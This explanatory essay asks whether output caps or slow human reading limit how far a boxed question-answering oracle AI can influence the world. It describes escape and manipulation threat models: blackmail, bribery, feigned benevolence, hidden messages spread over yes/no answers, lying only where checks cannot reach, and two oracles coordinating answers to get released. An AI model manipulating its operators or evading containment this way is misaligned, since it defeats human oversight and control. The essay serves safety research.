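# Low-bandwidth oracle AI and the human reader as a safety limit

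## What an oracle is and how its influence can be measured in bits

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended way of affecting the world is to answer questions. It does not send emails, move money or control machines. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. People might be able to safely consult a system far more capable than themselves if it could only answer questions. That depends on how much an answer can influence its reader, so some researchers have proposed limiting answers to a maximum length or a fixed list of options. But people read slowly, and that alone may limit what an oracle can accomplish. An explicit limit might then add little, at least until somebody starts acting on answers without reading them.

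The idea is still current. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites "Scientist AI" as a prominent example. This is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a non-agentic system that combines a model of the world with a question-answering component. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more skeptical of the claim that such systems do not act. It treats a language model that answers questions in a persisting world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text, with less control and a smaller "action-bandwidth" than other agents.

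### Why a perfect box still has an opening

Boxing means confining an AI so that it has no channel to the outside except those its operators allow. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a theoretical paper, describes a strict version in which a system called BoMAI runs on a disconnected computer, under an operating system with a mathematical proof of correctness, in a room with one door. BoMAI prints a text of bounded length on a screen, and a human operator in the room types back another bounded text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information leaves while the door stays shut, and the operator can go out only between episodes.

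An oracle's operator eventually leaves the room and remembers what was on the screen. A box that let nothing out would be useless, because nobody could learn anything from the system inside. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) note that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) presents the same fact as the appeal of the design, because the oracle can then influence the world only through its user. Both are right, and how reassuring this is depends on the user. A 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judged oracles probably safer than unconfined systems, but warned that an oracle could exploit psychological weaknesses.

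An oracle manipulates through its answers when it picks them for their effect on the reader rather than for their truth or usefulness. This is a concern if the system has goals that its operators do not share. Armstrong and O'Rourke list ways such a system might gain more control: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers whose subtle effects on the world eventually lead to its release. They count news aggregators as existing, very weak manipulative oracles because these programs deliver stories that reinforce what the user already thinks.

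An answer can also change events without deceiving anyone. The broader term for this is steering, which means making some outcomes more likely than they would have been. In a simulation that Armstrong and O'Rourke ran, investors and consumers respond to a published profit forecast. The company's final profit is 70 percent of what it would have made anyway plus 60 percent of the forecast. If the company would have made 6 and the forecast is 6, it makes 7.8. The only forecast that comes true after publication is 10.5. An oracle that published it would be perfectly accurate, but would also have raised the company's profit by 4.5. If people responded to forecasts differently, several forecasts could each come true once published, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that a predictor scored on accuracy could then lower its error by choosing among them.

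The best-known illustration of outright persuasion is a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran with two people in 2002. In private text chats, he played a boxed AI and tried to talk each of them (the "gatekeeper") into letting him out. He promised the first $10 and the second $20 if they held firm. Under the protocol he wrote up afterwards, the gatekeeper must keep talking for an agreed minimum time but may refuse for any reason or none. The AI player may not offer real money or favors, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to the release. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words or getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint does not count. Both players keep the conversation secret.

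Armstrong and O'Rourke report that the AI players had a high success rate in informal games of this kind. Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal, and later accounts are mixed. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of giving in. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player reports that the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting, and one commenter says a gatekeeper can win by answering every offer with the same refusal and being bored for two hours. Because the players were volunteers and the transcripts are secret, the games can't be used to estimate how often a real system would succeed. They do show that text alone has been enough to make some people give in, though with very little at stake.

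### Bits, entropy and capacity

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) supplied a unit, the bit, that can be used to compare a two-hour conversation with a one-word reply. He argued that engineers can ignore what a message means and consider only that the sender selected it from a set of possible messages. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each further bit doubles the number of options a receiver can tell apart, so a choice among N equally likely options carries log2(N) bits. A yes/no answer therefore carries 1 bit, and an answer from a list of 1,024 carries 10, because 2^10 = 1,024.

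When some options are likelier than others, the measure is entropy, the average information per choice:

H = −Σ p_i log2(p_i)

where p_i is the probability of option i. An oracle that answers "yes" nine times out of ten conveys about 0.47 bits per answer on average, because the reader could mostly have guessed. Entropy reaches its maximum when all options are equally likely. For a designer this is convenient: whatever the oracle's habits, its choice from N permitted answers can never average more than log2(N) bits.

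Many letters in ordinary prose are predictable, so it carries much less information than its length suggests. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess a text one character at a time. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. From such results, he estimated that when the preceding 100 characters are known, English has an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting spaces. Assuming, as Shannon did, an average word length of 4.5 letters, a 500-word answer has about 2,750 characters including spaces. At about 1 bit per character, it carries roughly 2,500 bits. Shannon's bounds give a range of about 1,650 to 3,600 bits.

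Researchers have now repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models, and the results agree with his. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured 925 short stories and found an average of 3.7 bits per token, the chunk of text that a model handles as one unit. At three or four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) also found a value within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, but in ordinary web text the value kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. A long answer therefore carries somewhat fewer bits per page than a short one.

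The figure of one bit per character applies to text that people write for ordinary purposes, so it is not a safe upper limit for an oracle. A system free to print any string of letters and spaces could convey up to 4.76 bits per character, or some 13,000 bits in the length of a 500-word answer. Most such strings are gibberish, which a person would notice but a program receiving them might not.

Counting bits also shows how much more the AI player in the role-play can say than a low-bandwidth oracle. If the player types for a total of one hour at 50 words a minute, the gatekeeper reads 3,000 words, or roughly 16,000 bits. Success with that many bits is weak evidence about what an oracle could do with ten bits.

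Channel capacity is the greatest rate at which a channel can carry information. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype, a machine that sends typed characters down a wire, with 32 symbols of equal duration. Each symbol represents 5 bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. More generally, if N(T) is the number of different signals that fit into a time T, the capacity is the value that log2(N(T))/T approaches as T grows. A channel can carry less than its capacity, and a teletype that only ever prints the same letter conveys no information. A person reading is also a channel. Their throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which they can take in distinguishable information, and experiments have found it to be very low compared with that of machines.

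### The chain from oracle to world

Shannon's model of communication runs from a source through a transmitter, a channel and a receiver to a destination. With an oracle the destination is usually a person who then does something, so the chain has to go on past the point where Shannon's ends:

oracle → message → reader → action → world

Let O be the oracle's choice of what to convey, M the message, R what the reader takes in, A everything the reader does as a result, and W the later state of the world. The useful quantity here is mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits that knowing Y gives about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), the initial uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

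A theorem called the data-processing inequality governs chains of this kind. Suppose X affects Z only by way of Y, so that anyone who knows Y learns nothing further about Z from X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This means that no later link can carry more information about the first link than an earlier one does. Xie gives a short proof in *Lecture 4* of a university course on information theory. The information that Y and Z jointly hold about X equals both I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z) and I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y). The last term is zero because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, and I(X; Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y). The two are equal only when Z keeps all the information that Y held about X.

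Applied link by link to the oracle, with N permitted answers, this gives

I(O; W) ≤ I(O; A) ≤ I(O; R) ≤ I(O; M) ≤ log2(N)

A doctor might ask an oracle about a patient, read a 500-word answer and prescribe one of eight drugs. The answer may hold 2,500 bits, but the prescription can pass on at most 3. The doctor may also remember some of the rest, repeat it to a colleague, and treat the next patient a little differently. A has to cover all of these effects for the bound to be meaningful, so in practice actions are the hardest link to count.

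The bound is reliable only under two conditions. First, the message must be the only route by which the oracle's choice can affect the world. Boxing is used to ensure this, and a hidden network connection would invalidate the theorem. Second, the count must exclude information that the oracle and the world already shared. A system trained on weather records has a good deal of mutual information with tomorrow's weather without having influenced it, so the count should include only the bits that the oracle's choice adds, given everything already settled when the question was asked. The total also grows with repeated questions, so a hundred answers, each chosen from a list of 1,024, can carry 1,000 bits between them.

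A bit is also not a unit of harm. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information, and a one-bit answer may settle what color to paint a fence or whether to start a war. The inequality limits how finely an oracle can select among outcomes, but not how much those outcomes differ in importance.

### Where a limit can sit

An explicit restriction on the answers, whether a maximum length or a fixed list, is an output cap, and it works on the message: no more than log2(N) bits enter the chain. (A low-bandwidth oracle is one with a cap so small that its designers believe no permitted answer is dangerous.) The reader limit sits one link further on and requires no design at all. A person with a throughput of r bits per second who spends T seconds on an answer takes in at most r × T bits. An institution can also restrict the action, for instance by letting a committee only approve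 or reject a plan that people drew up beforehand. If K different actions are possible, at most log2(K) bits get past that link. Putting these together,

I(O; W) ≤ the smallest of log2(N), r × T and log2(K)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader takes in 20 bits per second and spends one minute on a 500-word answer. The answer holds about 2,500 bits, and the reader gets at most 1,200 of them. Cutting the answer to 400 words would not lower that limit, because the answer would still hold more than 1,200 bits, but restricting the oracle to a list of 1,024 permitted answers would lower it to 10 bits. Settling the dispute over whether an output cap is redundant therefore requires measuring how fast people take in text, how long they spend on it, and how tight a cap must be before it, rather than the reader, sets the limit. It also requires knowing whether the resulting limit, from either source,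 is low enough to prevent harm.

Both of those questions apply only when someone reads the oracle's answer. A person might instead execute it, approve it or pass it to another program without taking in its content, and *From AGI to ASI* describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver toward autonomous systems. Without a reader, the term r × T drops out of the bound. The number of possible actions, K, may also stop limiting the oracle's influence. If a machine runs whatever program the oracle writes, every different program is a different action, so K is as large as N. A 10,000-byte file can carry up to 80,000 bits to the computer that runs it, and the only remaining limit is whatever cap the designers put on the message.

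## The view that answers must be restricted in advance

The case for an output cap starts from distrust of the reader. If an oracle is much better at persuading people than they are at resisting it, nobody can safely read a dangerous answer and then decide to ignore it, so the protection has to be in place before the oracle answers. If the oracle can only choose from a short fixed list of, say, 32 permitted answers, people can spend an afternoon considering what would happen if it gave each one. They can't do the same for 500-word answers, because 2,500 bits allow more than 10^750 different texts.

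### Short answers, inspection and resets

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed combining several precautions. Operators would ask the oracle specific questions and avoid long, undirected conversations, which give a manipulator time to learn what works on a particular person. They could also limit the output, in the strictest case to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Independent experts would inspect the answers, so that misleading one person would not be enough. The operators would reset the system after each answer to keep it from building up knowledge of the people it deals with.

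A choice among three options carries at most log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, which is too little for an argument, a bribe or a threat. But the three authors conceded that information accumulates over many small answers, and that limiting bandwidth does not stop an oracle from influencing people through what it answers. If it kept replying "undetermined" to questions about one line of research, scientists might drop it for another. This reply is especially useful to an oracle with an agenda because experts can sometimes show that a "yes" is wrong, but it is much harder to show that a system could have answered and didn't.

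Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined Toby Ord's version, in which the oracle can only answer yes or no and its operators reset it after every answer. He concluded that such an oracle might in principle be able to smuggle out a dangerous message, but that it is unclear whether this could work in practice. Much depends on how well the oracle can conceal its dishonest answers.

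Random checks can catch an oracle that lies to send a message, unless it can conceal its lies. Suppose an oracle tries to spell out a 100-bit message in 100 yes/no answers. (Each reset copy would first have to work out which bit was its own, perhaps from a date or an earlier result mentioned in the question.) If the true answers are unrelated to the message, about half will match it by chance, and the oracle has to lie about the other 50 or so. If people check a random 5 percent of the answers, each answer has a 2.5 percent chance of exposing a lie, and the whole message gets through undetected with probability 0.975^100, or about 8 percent. But the oracle may be able to tell which answers nobody can check. If it lies only on those, the checks never catch it, though the message takes more questions.

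### A fixed list and an estimate of what is dangerous

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits how much information the AI can output, and they state a condition under which the design would be safe. They assume, pessimistically, that at least one of the outputs available to an unrestricted oracle would lead to its escape, and that the oracle is capable of finding it. An escaped oracle could control its own reward and score far higher than any honest answer would allow. In *Oracle paper*, the post announcing the work, Armstrong compares the problem to one in cryptography, where Alice needs an answer from her oracle but the oracle must not pass key information to Eve, an eavesdropper.

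The designers first estimate K, the smallest number of bits that a dangerous message would need. They then write a list L of permitted answers that is short enough to stay below this, so that

log2|L| < K

where |L| is the number of answers on the list. The oracle picks one answer from L, and its operators score that answer once they know the outcome. The score closes the episode, and nothing that happens later counts toward it. If K were 10, a list of 512 answers (9 bits) would be short enough and a list of 2,048 (11 bits) would not.

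The condition concerns the oracle's choice, however long the answers are. If people write two 300-page plans and the oracle chooses between them, it contributes one bit, because it has no influence over what either plan contains. If the oracle had written the plans, they could carry hundreds of thousands of bits.

A short list helps because it is less likely to contain a bad answer, and one bad answer is enough to cause trouble. If, for illustration, each possible answer independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being an escape route, the probability that a list of N answers contained at least one would be 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^N. That is 0.003 percent for 32 answers, 0.1 percent for 1,000 and 63 percent for a million. An oracle searching for the highest score would find an escape route whenever the list contained one, whereas a system choosing at random from the million would almost certainly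 pick something harmless.

Armstrong simulated an oracle that predicts a number between −5 and 5, where the prediction influences the outcome and the penalty is the squared error. Armstrong placed a cheating answer in a tiny region around 2.5 that gets a perfect score by hacking the setup or tricking a person. When the oracle could choose only among the 11 whole numbers, it settled on −2 or −3 in all 1,000 runs, with an average penalty of about 1. When it could choose among 101 answers, in steps of a tenth, it found 2.5 and kept choosing it. The 11-answer limit also excluded the best honest answer, −2.5, which had a penalty of only 0.25. The result depends on where Armstrong put the cheating answer, since the 11-answer oracle would have found it at 3. The simulation illustrates the reasoning for restricting answers, but it is not evidence that dangerous answers are rare.

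### Scoring a stock pick

Armstrong's usual example is choosing a stock, which he works through in *Confirmed Selective Oracle* for a closely related design. The operators give the oracle a list of 1,000 stocks and ask which will rise the most in the coming year. The oracle names one, an answer that carries just under 10 bits. A year later the operators rank all 1,000 from largest rise to smallest and type in the rank of the chosen stock. The oracle's only objective is to make that number as low as possible. A random pick would have an average rank of 500.5, so an oracle that reliably picked a stock in the top ten would be very valuable.

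Armstrong counts it as an advantage that this method doesn't require anyone to define truth or accuracy. But the objective is not safe in itself. The oracle would name a particular stock if doing so would set off events that freed it, because it could then enter any number. Safety has to come from the short list and the conditions around it. Armstrong requires physical containment with no back-channels, no clarifying questions from the oracle, very little observation of it, and a perfect reset.

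The operators are going to act on the answer, so the oracle has to predict a world in which they have heard it. It picks the answer a in L that minimizes

E[rank(a) | the operators read a]

where E is the expected value. The result may not be the stock that would have done best if nobody had asked. Buying a stock can push up its price, and a leak can attract other investors or scare them off. The design therefore suits questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke call top-answer-preserving, meaning that the best answer is still the best once people have read it. Suppose that the leading stock would come 1st if the oracle said nothing and 4th if the oracle named it, while any other stock would come 10th or lower if named. The oracle still gives the right answer. The design would fail on the question of which restaurant will be emptiest tonight if everyone who heard the answer went there.

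In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to his oracles. One of his examples is choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, and the operators pick another team at random. After a year, they reward the oracle if they judge that its team did better. A random choice would earn the reward about half the time. An answer chosen from a million options carries about 20 bits, far less information than a page of text, even though nobody could vet the whole list line by line.

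One entry proposed asking for the most serious bug in a program. Each permitted answer would pair a location in the code with a type of bug, and experts would then search there. With 100,000 lines of code and four types of bug, there are 400,000 possible answers, or 18.6 bits. Another entry proposed asking which neighborhoods to evacuate before natural disasters, with any combination allowed as an answer. For 1,000 neighborhoods there are 2^1,000 combinations, so an answer could carry 1,000 bits, compared with about 10 if it could name only one neighborhood.

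The design works best when people can list the possible answers but can't tell which is best. An oracle that picks from a list can't explain a proof or propose an option that nobody had thought of. Armstrong also acknowledges that the operators can't have long discussions with it to clarify their terms.

### Why two safe answers can make a dangerous one

Using a safe short list several times to get a longer answer can be unsafe. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, Alice wants a 10-bit answer and has two oracles that can each give 5 bits. Oracle A supplies the first half and Oracle B supplies the second. Each chooses from a list L of 2^5 = 32 options, but Alice reads a pair from the much longer list L × L, which has 32 × 32 = 1,024 members. If the limit K is 8 bits, the pair exceeds it even though each half does not.

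The oracles don't need to communicate to exploit this. Suppose reading 01101 11001 would somehow lead Alice to release them both. Each oracle can work this out separately, so Oracle A outputs 01101 and Oracle B outputs 11001. Neither half would do anything alone, but together they free both oracles, which then collect far more reward than honest answers would have earned. Alice can't prevent this if she can't tell whether the first half is right until she has seen the second.

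If Alice can check each half separately, she runs Oracle A, verifies its answer, gives it its reward and shuts it down before starting Oracle B. Oracle A's reward now depends only on whether its answer, 01101, is the correct first half. If it isn't, Alice throws it away. By the time Oracle B runs, the first half is fixed at its correct value, so only 32 of the 1,024 pairs remain possible, which is a choice of 5 bits. Alice has to settle Oracle A's reward before she runs Oracle B, because if she waited until she had both halves, that reward would again depend on what the pair did to her.

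This design therefore works best for questions that Alice can split into small parts and verify one at a time. For example, experts searching for several bugs in a program can confirm each bug before they ask about the next. A 10-bit password cannot be checked this way, because nobody can tell whether the first five bits are right until they try the whole password.

### Rewards that end with the question

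Checking the parts one by one helps only if each oracle is indifferent to everything beyond its own part, so Armstrong and O'Rourke use an episodic reward. The operators score each answer before its episode ends and ask nothing further in the meantime, and the oracle's objective covers only that episode.

Limiting the oracle's goal to the current question is also meant to address the problem of small answers adding up. Suppose an oracle answers ten questions with 5 bits each. If it maximizes its total reward over many years, it may give worse answers to all ten so that together they spell out a 50-bit message that frees it. If it maximizes only its reward for the current question, it has no incentive to do this, because being freed nine questions later adds nothing to that reward and any departure from the best answer lowers it.

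Long episodes can still cause trouble. The stock-picking oracle has to wait a year for its score, so it has an incentive to influence anything that could affect the score during that year. One contest entry suggested that an oracle could choose the best course of action from a list written by people, and that judges could score the consequences later. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI were about to arise and one action on the list would stop it, the oracle would recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum reward. A question that the operators can score within a week leaves less time for this kind of problem.

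It is less clear whether engineers can build an oracle with such a narrow objective. When a commenter on *Oracle paper* asked whether the design assumed that the AI would behave well, Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make that reward episodic and train the oracle accordingly. Some commenters on *Contest* thought that this expected too much of training. One argued that a system that cares only about its own reward would look nearly the same in tests as one that cares equally about its copies' rewards, and that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, does not separate single-episode goals from longer-term ones. Another objected that showing that manipulation would not increase an oracle's reward does not show that training will produce an oracle that never manipulates.

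These objections don't refute the logic of the episodic oracle, but they greatly weaken the case for relying on one. Designers who can't verify what their oracle is pursuing can depend only on the cap, and they have to apply it to all the answers the oracle and its copies will ever give.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to manipulate without limiting the length of the answer. Before anyone sees the answer, a random device erases it with some small probability, and the oracle is scored on the answer only if the device erases it. Suppose the operators ask for a company's share price next month. If the device erases the answer, they wait a month, and an automatic system compares the hidden prediction with the real price. If the answer survives, they read it, and its accuracy doesn't affect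 the reward. No one reads the answers that are scored, so the oracle can't gain by influencing a reader, and the design needs no cap on length. In Armstrong's simulation, where the device erased one answer in ten, this oracle showed no tendency toward the cheating answer and learned to predict correctly what would happen without its influence.

One disadvantage is that the answers describe a world in which nobody read them. The operators also must not ask again after an erasure, because if they did, the oracle could gain by influencing what they do with the next answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle could instead assume all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then base everything on an extremely unlikely world full of frustrated operators. If the chance of erasure is 1 in 100, the probability of ten erasures in a row is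 10^−20. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeat questions.

A long answer can also be dangerous whatever the oracle's motives. Several entries in *Contest* would have a counterfactual oracle predict future articles or messages. A hostile AI might arise in the world where nobody saw the prediction, and an accurate prediction could then include text it had written to manipulate its readers. The commenter who raised this concluded that nobody should use counterfactual oracles with long answers. Another participant found that too categorical, since such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. A cap on length would at least limit how much of the hostile text could get through.

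### The missing estimate of K

The low-bandwidth design requires an estimate of K, and nobody has shown how to make one. K can't be a single number for all messages, because the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the harm it can do, which depends on the options, the readers and their plans. Some critics of output caps think a few bits can steer events even when the options look unimportant.

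In *Contest*, Armstrong suggests asking an oracle which of his friends will surprise him the most over the next two weeks. He notes that the oracle would have only "three bits or so of optimisation power" and that none of these friends is particularly important to the world. The choice of options matters because the same three bits could do far more damage if the options were eight heads of state.

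One contest entry proposed asking the oracle itself for K. The operators would ask how few bits it would need, if it were malevolent, to inflict significant harm on humanity, and would accept only a rounded number to keep the reply very short. The entrant reasoned that if the oracle lied, people would probably not want to read any of its answers anyway. But this assumes that people would know it had lied. An oracle that stood to gain from longer answers could overstate the number, and the operators would then set the cap too high.

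Designers could instead examine the list and consider what would follow if people acted on each answer. This is feasible for 32 options and perhaps for 1,000, but it catches only the consequences that people can foresee. A more capable oracle might choose a stock because of a chain of events that none of the reviewers would have imagined. The cap still makes such a plan harder to carry out, because the oracle has to find it among options that people wrote for other purposes. Designers can't calculate how much harder by counting bits, because that depends on facts about the world.

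Neither the 2012 paper nor Armstrong and O'Rourke's treats slow reading as a safeguard. K is the length of a message that would be dangerous to someone who absorbed all of it, so a person who absorbs only part of a long answer may have some additional protection.

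## The view that the human reader already sets the limit

Suppose an oracle answers an official's question with a 100,000-word report, and the official has ten minutes to read it. At an ordinary reading speed, the official gets through about 2,400 words, which hold about 13,000 of the report's roughly 550,000 bits. The official's decision would have been the same if the oracle had written something different on the pages the official never opened.

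A person can be thought of as a low-bandwidth channel because, by the data-processing inequality, a reader with a throughput of r bits per second can pass on at most r × T bits of the oracle's choices after T seconds of reading. An oracle that writes more than its reader can read therefore gains no extra influence through that reader. This limit doesn't depend on the oracle's intelligence. A more capable system can choose its 13,000 bits better, but the official still can't take in more than that in ten minutes.

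Psychologists and neuroscientists have published measurements of r, and the inequality is a theorem. But those researchers were studying people, not oracles, so using their figures as a safety limit is an inference. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for collaboration between people and AI agents, comes close to making this inference. It treats human reading and listening as the bottleneck on what an agent can convey to a person, but uses this to calculate how long an exchange takes, not how much an agent could manipulate someone.

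### Where the figure of 10 bits per second comes from

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of the past century and concludes that people perceive, act and think at about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister look for tasks with a clear standard of success and count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. In typing, for example, hitting a different key counts as a different action, but taking 92 milliseconds over a keystroke instead of 91 does not.

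An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words per second. At five characters per word and about one bit per character, this gives

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

The low value of one bit per character comes from Shannon's work on the predictability of English. Typists depend on that predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random characters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is again about 10 bits.

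Slow fingers might explain this figure, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. One record holder took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so the competitor took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second.

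Having to hold the cube in memory for a few seconds may have slowed the competitor down, but a longer wait does not always lower the rate. In the memory sport of speed cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and recall its order five minutes later. One record holder studied a deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second. In another event, contestants memorize binary digits for five minutes, and the record of 1,467 digits is only 4.9 bits per second.

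These are champions at unusual tasks, but laboratory experiments with simpler tasks give similar results. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people watch two to ten lamps and press the key that matched the one that lit up. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, as one would expect if people process information at a fixed rate. A later version of the experiment gave a rate of about 5 bits per second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated the capacity of cognitive control (selecting and prioritizing information) at 3 to 4 bits per second by varying the uncertainty of what people saw and how long they saw it.

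All these figures count only choices that affect the outcome of the task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a person turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The turn needs precise coordination of fingers, joints and touch, but the person makes only one decision, to turn that face. The decision is what matters for an oracle's influence, because advice can change which face the person turns without changing how their fingers move.

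### How fast people read

Reading is faster than 10 bits per second even by Zheng and Meister's own account. Their table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. They treat these rates as the same order of magnitude as 10. That is reasonable for comparing human behavior with sense organs that take in a billion bits per second, but a factor of four or five matters more for a safety limit.

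The reading figure comes from eye movements. The eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 letters per second, or 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per letter. At five letters per word, that would be 336 to 540 words per minute, which is faster than most people read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants, found that adults silently read an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Fiction is read faster mostly because its words are shorter.

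To convert Brysbaert's average to bits, take 5.5 characters per word, including the space:

238 × 5.5 / 60 ≈ 22 characters per second

At one bit per character, the average reader takes in about 22 bits per second. Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character gives 13 to 28 bits per second. According to Education Progress, an education website, most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, or 16 to 28 bits per second at one bit per character. These figures assume that the reader absorbs all the information on the page, so for ordinary prose they are more likely to be too high than too low.

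The figure for speech needs a similar correction. A study of 17 languages found that speakers of each transmit about 39 bits per second, because languages that are spoken faster carry less information per syllable. Zheng and Meister point out that this figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second when researchers count information at the level of words instead of sounds.

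The object-recognition figure comes from a very short test. Participants saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. If each name is one of about 1,000 common nouns, two names carry about 20 bits, which works out to about 40 bits per second. The experiment did not test whether participants could sustain that rate for ten minutes.

The evidence suggests that an oracle would not gain much by trying to get around slow reading with speech, words flashed on a screen, or one day a brain implant. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study comparing reading with listening, found that people's natural reading rate is very close to their most efficient listening rate, and earlier studies had found good comprehension of speech at up to 275 words per minute. If reading and listening have nearly the same limit, the bottleneck is probably in processing language and not in the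 eyes. Speed readers can reach 700 words per minute, but they understand less. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. Jiang, however, leaves open whether there is a faster stream of thought that an implant could reach, because all existing measurements come from people using their natural senses and muscles.

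### The dispute over what the figure leaves out

The main published objection is that 10 bits per second ignores most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in 2024 that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate." He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later published a comment making this case. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that deliberate thinking seems to be this slow, but argue that people control their movements unconsciously at a much higher rate, using most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

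This objection barely weakens the argument about oracles. A written answer reaches a person through reading, and text can't take control of the reflexes that keep a person upright. Sauerbrei called the case for conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight," and Xie and Alanwar still use the low figures for language, reading and deliberate choice. They also cite another researcher's estimates of about 52 bits per second for cognition as a whole and 18 for text. The estimate for text is close to the value from Brysbaert's reading speeds.

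A harder problem for the reader limit is that text might affect people in ways they don't notice. Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain could store a lot of visual detail without awareness, and they answer with a well-known experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The edges the kittens saw covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, and this changed the wiring of their visual cortex. But even a brain that had perfectly learned the new range would have acquired only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister accept that unnoticed stimuli could in principle get past the 10-bit limit, but they say nobody has made a convincing proposal for how.

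The kittens raised in a striped room show that a large change in the brain can reflect very little information. But a page contains many more particular details than a striped room, so a reader may still absorb some of them without noticing. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) cites experiments in which people retained much more of a scene than they could report. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, a paper on unconscious perception, notes that hidden stimuli had no influence on behavior in many experiments. It adds that the limits of such influence are still unknown, partly because researchers hide the stimuli in different ways.

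People can also find it harder to resist what they fail to notice. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsushima and colleagues, who had people do a demanding visual task while irrelevant dots moved in the background. When only 5 percent of the dots moved together, people could not tell which way they were going, yet the motion strongly disrupted their performance. When more dots moved together and people could see the direction, they were better able to keep the motion from interfering. When the researchers made the motion harder to see, the percentage of dots moving together that caused the most disruption rose.

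That result is a reason to doubt that readers can protect themselves by staying alert. It is much weaker evidence against the limit on bits, because distracting somebody takes very little information. The dots made people worse at a task but didn't give them a detailed plan to carry out. So r × T is a well-supported limit on what people can deliberately use from a text, and a plausible but unproved limit on everything the text does to them.

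The slowness of human action provides some further protection. A reader can affect the world only through what they say and do, and Zheng and Meister find that deliberate action is about as slow as perception. If ten minutes of reading somehow left a million hidden bits in someone's memory, that person would need more than a day of continuous action at 10 bits per second to pass them on. But people live for decades, so this only delays the effect.

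### Which figure a safety argument should use

Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second is a typical value for many kinds of behavior, but a safety argument should use a rate that readers are unlikely to exceed. If designers assume 10 and the real rate is 40, four times as much information gets through as they planned for, whereas assuming too high a rate only makes them more careful than necessary.

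The table gives the number of bits that could reach one person in ten minutes under different assumptions.

| Assumed rate (bits per second) | Basis | Bits in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Top of the range for cognitive control in Wu and colleagues | 2,400 |
| 10 | Zheng and Meister's general figure | 6,000 |
| 22 | Brysbaert's average for non-fiction | 13,000 |
| 50 | Top of Zheng and Meister's range for object recognition | 30,000 |
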